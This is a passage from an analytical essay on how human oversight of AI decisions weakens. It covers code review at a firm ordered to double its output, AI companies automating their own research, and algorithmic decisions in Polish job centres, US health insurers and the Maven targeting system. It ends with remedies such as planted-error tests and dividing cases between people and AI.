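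Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. On that account, they replaced routine approval with closer attention at important moments.

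But the same numbers could arise without anyone becoming more watchful. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked, so she has little need to interrupt. Suppose all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when the agent runs freely. The overall rate is then 5% if a fifth of turns run freely and 9% if two-fifths do. Anthropic would have to compare new and experienced users within each mode to rule this out. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

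Long unsupervised runs were rare, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, so users may have been becoming more comfortable giving the agent freedom it could already have handled.

Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default way to decide whether an agent's action can go ahead on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests, which suggests that many were approving out of habit. The company also reports that the automatic check did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If users were approving out of habit, they gave up little control when the default changed. The 97% alone can't establish that they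 were, since users who reviewed each request carefully would also approve most of them if the agent was good.

Business users who chose auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than others, though people with a lot of code to write have more reason to choose it. From now on, the share of sessions that run freely will be a weaker measure of users' trust, because many people never change a default.

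More expert users also seem to hand over larger pieces of work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, Anthropic found that those who knew more about the subject of their work got more done with each instruction.

### An order to double output

A usage log from one product can't show what happens to the colleagues who have to check the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at the software firm whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave engineers twelve months to double the number of *pull requests* they each merged per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. The firm did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools.

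| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share written by AI, by the firm's own label | near zero | about 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The order itself had little immediate effect. Developers produced about 12% more when they began using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

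The total number of pull requests grew more than output per person, to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests the firm used to handle, people had reviewed 89. It now handled about 310, of which people reviewed about 211. People therefore reviewed more than twice as many as before, yet the number that no colleague looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Overload would produce this pattern if a person can read only so much code carefully. But a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the faults.

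Review became thinner overall, but reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. After the order, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

A shortage of reviewers slowed the firm for a while. The slowest tenth of changes that received written comments used to take at least about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The firm's overall times fell anyway because it sent fewer changes to reviewers and allowed automatic approval of some.

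### What a stable revert rate can show

When a merged change causes trouble, engineers can *revert* it, restoring the code as it was. At this firm, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if AI had added a lot of code that visibly broke the product. The reverts also show that engineers could still undo a bad change once someone noticed it.

Human control also depends on people noticing faults, and the revert rate is a poor measure of how well they do this. Suppose 2% of merged changes contain a serious fault and people spot half of these in time to revert them. Reverts then equal 1% of changes, and another 1% have an undetected fault. If the fault rate doubles to 4% and busier people spot only a quarter of the faults, reverts still equal 1%, but the share of changes with an undetected fault rises to 3%. With 3.1 times as many merged changes, the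 firm would have about nine times as many undetected faults.

Engineers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. Neither test would detect a security hole that takes a year to find.

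He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. The firm could have checked whether reviewers still had control by planting faults, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and giving the automated reviewers the same test.

The firm was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere have similar trouble. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said that AI reviewers helped with speed and quality, but survey respondents who used them found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. People may turn to AI review because they are already behind, which would hide a benefit. One company, StrongDM, has ended human review as a matter of policy and tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

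### How AI companies build AI

AI companies delegate programming to their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. According to the news site Infobae, the company said in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. By June, its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

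These figures measure who wrote the code. An engineer who plans a change in detail and then instructs Claude to rewrite half of its draft may add as much to Claude's share as one who merges the first draft without reading it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring delegation, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Consistently giving AI too much credit would inflate the estimated share more than its growth, while a change in the models' standards over time could distort both. Small changes in standards are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months, but having people rate a sample of the same work would be a useful check.

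Claude led this work under human supervision. Anthropic measures supervision separately, as its ability to oversee agents on its systems and intervene. Being able to stop an agent is different from checking its conclusions. A researcher might watch an agent run 50 experiments, able to halt any of them, and still accept a mistaken summary of the results. The 26% is therefore evidence of how much people delegate, but it doesn't measure how carefully they check.

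Claude takes over some decisions that require judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. An eightfold increase in code has therefore accompanied perhaps a doubling in the pace of progress, which is another reason not to use the amount of code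 to measure how much of the job people have handed over.

METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. That judgment is compatible with the 26% figure if Claude mostly leads smaller or more routine work.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. Even to people with full access, the evidence was open to several interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have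 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which gives people time to act only if they can tell when a model has crossed it.

Other companies are moving in the same direction, but comparable numbers are scarce. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes disclosures from two leading labs in a single week of September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish the same measurements it does, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum.

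Public code gives a partial view of the wider industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use. This is a minimum, because AI-written code doesn't always leave traces. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

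So review held up much better in these repositories than at the firm He and colleagues studied. But companies may supervise the code they publish differently from their private code, which they use to build their most advanced models.

### Rivals or reviewers

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. It connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a job is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job can get. If engineers once spent an eighth of their week reading colleagues' code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take the whole week.

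A shortage of reviewers limits a company only while it requires human review. The firm in He and colleagues' study reached its target partly by letting some work bypass human review, and StrongDM eliminated it altogether. Review capacity can therefore explain why delegation slows for some months, but not why some companies wait for their reviewers and others don't.

People inside AI companies point to competition. Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI progress. PyTorchKR reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Anthropic also says it would expect its own measurements to change if companies coordinated on pace.

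Under strategic complementarity, a firm that wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone would behave this way. A company near the front might also favour a pause because it would preserve its lead. The staff who signed have less obvious reason to exaggerate, though many of them probably own shares in their employers. None of this measures the effect of competition, and nobody has run an experiment that shows AI companies how much their rivals delegate to AI and tests whether they then change how much they delegate themselves.

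In Chen and Stratton's data, firms that sell software produced more of it after buying AI tools, while firms that use software internally, such as a bank maintaining its trading platform, did not, even though their engineers also sped up. Software sellers may face more pressure from rivals to turn saved time into new features, or they may simply have more use for extra code than a bank does.

### Strong programmers first

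Before they used AI, the early adopters at the firm He and colleagues studied were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers. The heaviest users then roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. The weak-performer explanation predicts the opposite. However, pull requests measure activity rather than skill, and the most prolific developers may also have had the most work waiting, which could explain why they adopted AI early.

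Adopting AI raised output by about 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Managers gained most, at about 86%. Many of them had written little code before, so they most resemble the weak performer who delegates what she can't do quickly herself, though their weakness was probably a lack of time and practice.

The weak-performer explanation accounts better for who benefits from AI than for who hands work to it. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research in which access to an AI coding tool raised productivity most among newer and more junior developers. But expecting a large benefit from ChatGPT did not lead Danish office workers to use it. Among programmers too, the people with the most to gain from a tool seem to be different from those who hand it the most work.

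Strong programmers may be better at spotting an agent's mistakes, which would make their delegation safer, but their colleagues may also check their work less. In the open repositories, the lower review rate for AI-written code disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so the difference seems to come from a few prolific contributors. The researchers call the most prolific "fleet operators" because they run many agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, other people formally reviewed about half of the fleet operators' changes, but that share later fell below 30%.

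## Where human control weakens first

An engineer who misses a fault in AI-written code can usually restore the old version once someone notices. Many other decisions are harder to undo, and the person who approves them may never learn that one was wrong. The rule a service agent can use to decide when a check is worth her time also predicts where people will stop checking first.

### Four conditions

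As before, a check pays when wv < reL (value of a minute × minutes per check < share of errors caught × AI's error rate × checker's own loss). Control should therefore weaken first where:

1. Decisions are many. A long queue raises w.
2. Each check takes long for what it catches. A checker spends v/(re) minutes for every error she finds. In the complaint example that is 100 minutes, and it would be 500 if the AI erred 2% of the time.
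3. Errors surface late or harm someone else. If only half of all errors ever come to light, and the checker bears a tenth of the harm from those, L is a twentieth of the total harm.
4. Rivals or superiors reward speed. This raises w. A superior may also penalise overrides. If each one costs the checker k, catching an error saves her only L − k, and a check pays when wv < re(L − k).

The effects of these conditions multiply. On an ordinary day, the service agent spends 8 minutes on a check that saves her 16. If her time becomes 50% more valuable, those 8 minutes are worth 12 ordinary minutes, which is still less than the check saves. If instead her loss from an error falls by a third, the check saves her 10.7 minutes, which is still more than the 8 she spends. She keeps checking in either case, but if both changes happen, she spends the equivalent of 12 minutes to save 10.7, so she stops.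 A workplace can therefore go through one of these changes with no visible effect and lose its checks when the other happens.

The rule counts harm to other people only to the extent that the checker feels it. Most people care about strangers, so L includes conscience, but conscience works poorly when nobody tells the checker about the harm.

At Polish job centres and American health insurers, and in the US military, a person formally approved each decision. All three cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human control survives under the same conditions, only whether those conditions were present and which ones mattered.

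### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the internet and human rights, a clerk interviewed each person, the program scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total decided what help the person could apply for. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

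*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed the computer's profiling result in 0.58% of cases, although they could do so. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say, and a belief that the computer was objective.

In the rule, lack of time is a high w, fear of supervisors is a high k, and faith in the computer is a low estimate of e. The harm from a wrong profile fell on the unemployed person, who often did not know what the interview was for. But the second condition fits badly, because the clerk had just talked to the person and a second look at the profile would have taken little extra time. If clerks disagreed with the program but kept quiet, the penalty for saying so probably mattered more than the effort of checking.

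The 0.58% override rate is hard to interpret, partly because clerks may not have disagreed with the program often. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) says that critics of the earlier system had objected to clerks' discretion, and that the program's supporters presented it as a way to standardise assessments across the country. A clerk who never overrode the program was therefore doing what the reform intended. The rate also misses any influence clerks had during the interview, when they could change the score by choosing a different answer from the list, without recording an override.

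It is also unclear whether the program deserved the clerks' trust. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the law mentioned the three profiles but left out the scoring, which existed only in the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that when outsiders can't see an algorithm, they often can't tell whether its makers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data.

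### Health insurers' denials

The evidence on American insurers comes from two companies, and it covers different conditions at each.

At Cigna, human control was weak because doctors spent very little time on each claim. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an article by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the company's doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims because the treatment did not match the diagnosis on a list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

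Cigna replied that the software is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. If the list is sound, 1.2 seconds may be enough to review a claim. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and whoever wrote the list decides the claims.

A UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, then narrowed the target to 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The pressure of that target gives an employee a large k, however good her judgement is. UnitedHealth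 says that the algorithm only guides care and that doctors decide what the insurance covers.

Patients' families sued, alleging that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The overturn rate is not the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The appeal rate matters more for control. If it is right, 100,000 denials lead to about 200 appeals, and nobody at the company learns whether the other 99,800 were mistakes.

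These remain allegations. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let two claims based on the insurance contract go ahead and dismissed the others, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm had driven the denials. A US Senate subcommittee's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The rise could have happened because staff deferred to software or because executives decided to spend less.

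### Military targets

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces selected targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images with intercepted communications to form one picture of the battlefield, then proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapon.

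*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*, the military promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The time reviewers had for each target is not public. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but teams working in parallel could have spent longer on each. Fifty teams working around the clock, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target. The military had also studied many of the targets years earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers' windows were "exceedingly small".

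Otherwise, the setting closely meets the conditions. Commanders prized speed, the people harmed were foreigners in a country at war, and a reviewer might never learn what a missile had hit. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers actually lost control concerns one strike.

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that there is no final count.

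There are few official findings. The Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation by late November. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building itself, not at the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby. That conclusion does not explain why anyone took the building for a military target. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

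Press reports go further, but rely mainly on unnamed sources, who disagree about AI:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the site was probably on a target list compiled by people over decades. Analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images.
- Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* passes on a New York Times report that military investigators would probably blame old data.
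- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes what three sources told CNN. The targeting software displayed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and officials ignored them for "expediency".
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.
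- O'Connor cites other reports in which officials also blamed over-reliance on AI.

The companies involved have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

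On this evidence, Minab looks more like people failing to recheck a list that other people had made than like people deferring to an AI's judgement. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places it alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified civilians in 2021 that killed ten. Software that shortens planning from days to minutes still matters here, because it leaves less time for anyone to recheck the list. If CNN's sources are right, officials could have checked the list but didn't, to save time, which is an example of the fourth condition.

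Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. The check on Minab was slow. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering the usual intelligence review.

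There is little evidence on Maven's wider record. According to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as poor weather. It has probably improved since. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced. Other changes in the fighting may explain the increase, but the result does not support the claim that the AI made strikes safer.

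### Habit and falling effort

Human control can weaken over time even if none of the four conditions gets worse. This can happen through *habituation*, which means responding less to something the more often one encounters it. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct proposals may approve the next one before she has understood it.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites research on workplace software in which people checked a new system's output carefully at first but gradually came to accept it passively as the system became familiar. It also cites decades of studies in aviation and medical monitoring, where neither experience nor training reliably stopped people from following bad automated advice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises more recent experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people adopted an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher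 confidence even after the AI had erred.

Short experiments can find low scrutiny, but they can't show whether scrutiny declines over months, and there is little direct evidence of such a decline with today's AI tools. The hospital radiologists' falling rejection rate could reflect either habituation or learning. A change in the AI would help to distinguish the two. People who had learned that they could check less should resume checking if the AI got worse or errors became more harmful, while people acting from habit would keep approving its output.

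People can also reasonably put in less effort when the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications, with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. According to Yao, the recruiters with the better AI disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

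The service agent also stopped checking when her AI improved, but she gained from it. The recruiters' decisions got worse, so they seem to have cut their effort by more than the AI's quality justified. A mediocre AI keeps a recruiter alert by making an obvious mistake every few applications, while a better AI rarely makes one. Dell'Acqua's task lasted only one session, so the result doesn't show whether people correct themselves after a bad outcome, or whether they would ever hear of one.

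### Losing the skill to check

A person can decide to check more carefully tomorrow, but she can't recover a skill she has stopped practising just by deciding to. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that military analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. They need some way to learn this.

Medicine has some of the clearest measurements. Yao cites Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied how often doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may account for part of the drop. Caosun and Aral also cite a year-long study that found "intuition rust" in cancer specialists, whose judgement gradually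 dulled while AI support was making them more productive.

People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe who used AI, so he looked for signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who fitted this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

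Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this to mean that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to support practice, and that those who qualify are mostly in the second group.

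The effect on ordinary users is small, and AI may not be the cause. Losing interest could have led people both to improve more slowly and to copy more answers. Randomised experiments make the causal link more believable. In one that Yao reviews, high-school students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades in maths practice but 17% worse grades in exams without it. Students whose AI tutor gave only hints avoided the loss. In another experiment, over three months, AI improved patent lawyers' drafting. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been given it outperformed those who had not, while junior lawyers who had been given it did no better on average but had more very good and very poor results.

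Caosun and Aral built a model of how such losses add up. A worker's skill S changes at the rate

κS̄(1 − u) − κS,

where S̄ is the highest skill she could reach, u is how intensively she uses AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. Her skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half her potential.

Suppose the service agent starts at full skill, catching 80% of errors, and her catch rate falls in proportion to her skill. If u is 0.6 and κ is 0.3 a year, her skill after t years is 0.4 + 0.6e^(−0.3t) of its starting level. After about six years, her skill has halved and her catch rate is 40%, the point at which an 8-minute check stops being worth her time. Until then she would check every reply, missing a few more errors each year, and after that she would stop checking.

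The 0.3 comes from the researchers' illustrations, not from data, and a worker losing half their skill because they use AI half the time seems too harsh for most jobs. The model also treats all AI use as lost practice, although reading a draft critically can be practice. It is more useful for showing that even a manager who foresees the loss of skill may choose AI, because the gains come first. A manager judged on this quarter's output has little reason to care about later years, and the less she cares, the more kinds of AI she will adopt that leave the worker less productive in the long run.

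### Fewer overrides, or a better AI?

Override rates may be falling simply because AI has improved. It is sensible to trust a better system more, and checking it takes time away from customers or patients. Albergotti's account of Minab suggests that a computer comparison of satellite images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school that human analysts missed.

The two supervisors had equal override rates but very different degrees of control, and a falling override rate is just as ambiguous a sign of control. Suppose two offices start with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers who catch 80% of its errors and never override a correct answer.

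| | Office with a better AI | Office with careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 10% → 2% | stays at 10% |
| Share of errors caught | stays at 80% | 80% → 16% |
| Override rate | 8% → 1.6% | 8% → 1.6% |
| Wrong answers approved | 2% → 0.4% | 2% → 8.4% |

Planting errors for reviewers to find would quickly show the difference between the two offices. Out of 50 planted errors, reviewers in the first office would catch about 40 and those in the second about 8. An insurer could slip in old claims that independent doctors had already judged, and an army could put a school in the target list for an exercise. The errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers must not be able to guess which week the test is on.

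Planted errors measure r but not e, the AI's real error rate. To measure e, someone has to redo a random sample of approved cases without seeing the AI's answer. In Poland, a second clerk could have interviewed a few hundred people again and compared the profiles. It would also be useful to test every year how well people perform with the AI switched off, since a slow loss of skill may not show while the AI is running. Records of how long wrong decisions stood before anyone reversed them would show whether people change decisions in time, which is the other half of control.

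These measurements may show both that trust is justified and that human control is gone. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases and its reviewer catches nothing, she approves one wrong answer per 1,000, and by the checking rule she may be right not to review them. Gradual disempowerment could proceed through many such handovers, each reasonable given the AI's record. But if an update or an unfamiliar kind of case raises the error rate to 5%, she would approve 50 wrong answers per 1,000, and her override rate would still be zero.

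## Changes to training, workload and checking

A reviewer may approve wrong AI answers because she overrates her own judgement, has too many cases, acts from habit or loses little when an error gets through. The remedy depends on the cause. A service agent who catches only 30% of errors gains little from more time, and training does little to help if an agent has 40 customers waiting.

### Showing people their own record

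People who misjudge their own accuracy may do better if they can compare it with the AI's. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave participants advice from an algorithm and told them it was right 70% of the time. Participants looked for cancer in mammograms or judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On their own, they typically got about 95% of the easier images right but only about 52% of the harder ones. On an equal mix of easier and harder images, someone with that accuracy would score 73.5% alone, 70% by always following the algorithm, and 82.5% by following it only on the harder images.

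Participants tended to ignore the algorithm on easier images and rely on it on harder ones. More chances to learn about it through feedback, practice and hints made them rely on it more and test its advice more. But the choice of when to rely on it was unusually clear, since most people can feel the difference between knowing and guessing. By contrast, Fügener and colleagues' participants had to pick out the individual images they would get wrong, and did so poorly.

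Feedback does not always help. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others, who gave people a simple rule for guessing which students had earned honours. The rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants read that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Most still departed from it and scored lower, and they did so more when they got feedback. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people also kept following poor algorithmic advice after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

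Calibration training would teach people how often they are right when they feel sure. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, so this feedback did not eliminate their overconfidence, at least over 30 statements.

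The researchers estimate that correcting people's confidence in their own judgement would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. They weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's far too little weight, so a course that taught them to doubt themselves would not address their error. The accuracy estimates, like Caplin and colleagues' simulation of accurate self-assessment, assume a complete correction, which a real course may not achieve.

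### Fewer cases or more time

The service agent in the earlier example should stop checking on a very busy day, when a minute is worth three times as much as usual. A limit on complaints per agent would make checking worthwhile again if it brought the value of a minute below twice the usual value. A manager could instead reserve an hour a day for checking, during which the agent takes no new complaints.

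An hour a day allows only seven 8-minute checks. If the agent handles 60 complaints a day and the AI gets 10% of them wrong, checking seven at random catches about one error every two days. If software can pick out seven complaints on which the AI is wrong 40% of the time, checking those instead catches more than two errors a day.

People may also keep working fast after time pressure ends. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had 159 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens in four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. Once people had worked against the clock, they stayed fast after the timers disappeared. If workers react the same way, limiting workload all day should help more than giving them a calm hour after a rushed morning. The experiment lasted only 20 minutes, though,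 and people may slow down again given longer.

Neither measure helps when overload isn't the cause. The Alibaba supervisors had no more simultaneous chats than their colleagues, but the company paid them for the quality of their own chats, not the AI's.

### Which cases to send to people

Having a person review every case is often not the most accurate arrangement. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review of experiments, finds that, on average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Dividing the cases between people and AI could therefore improve results.

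Agarwal and colleagues base the division on two quantities. One is x, the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The estimates have to be reliable, so that 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true. The other is V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the estimate x. An AI that always picks the likelier answer is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. The AI should therefore decide alone when

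max{x, 1 − x} > V(x),

and a person should decide the rest. With three of the estimates from the experiment, the rule works like this:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

If each row had 100 statements, the AI alone would get 214 right, and people who saw its estimates would get 216 right. Dividing the statements would give 221 right answers (76 + 64 + 81).

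A person who used the estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. Automation helps here only because people override the AI too often when it is confident.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If so, measuring V(x) once is enough to predict the results of many arrangements. The researchers tested their predictions by having new participants judge 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

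| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. This arrangement also cut people's average time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting the statements the AI decided. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements left to them made no clear difference.

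The predictions were close. The largest miss was for people working without AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are somewhat easier for people too.

People have less to add when the AI is better. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should decide 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and that their help would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Having people decide every statement would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

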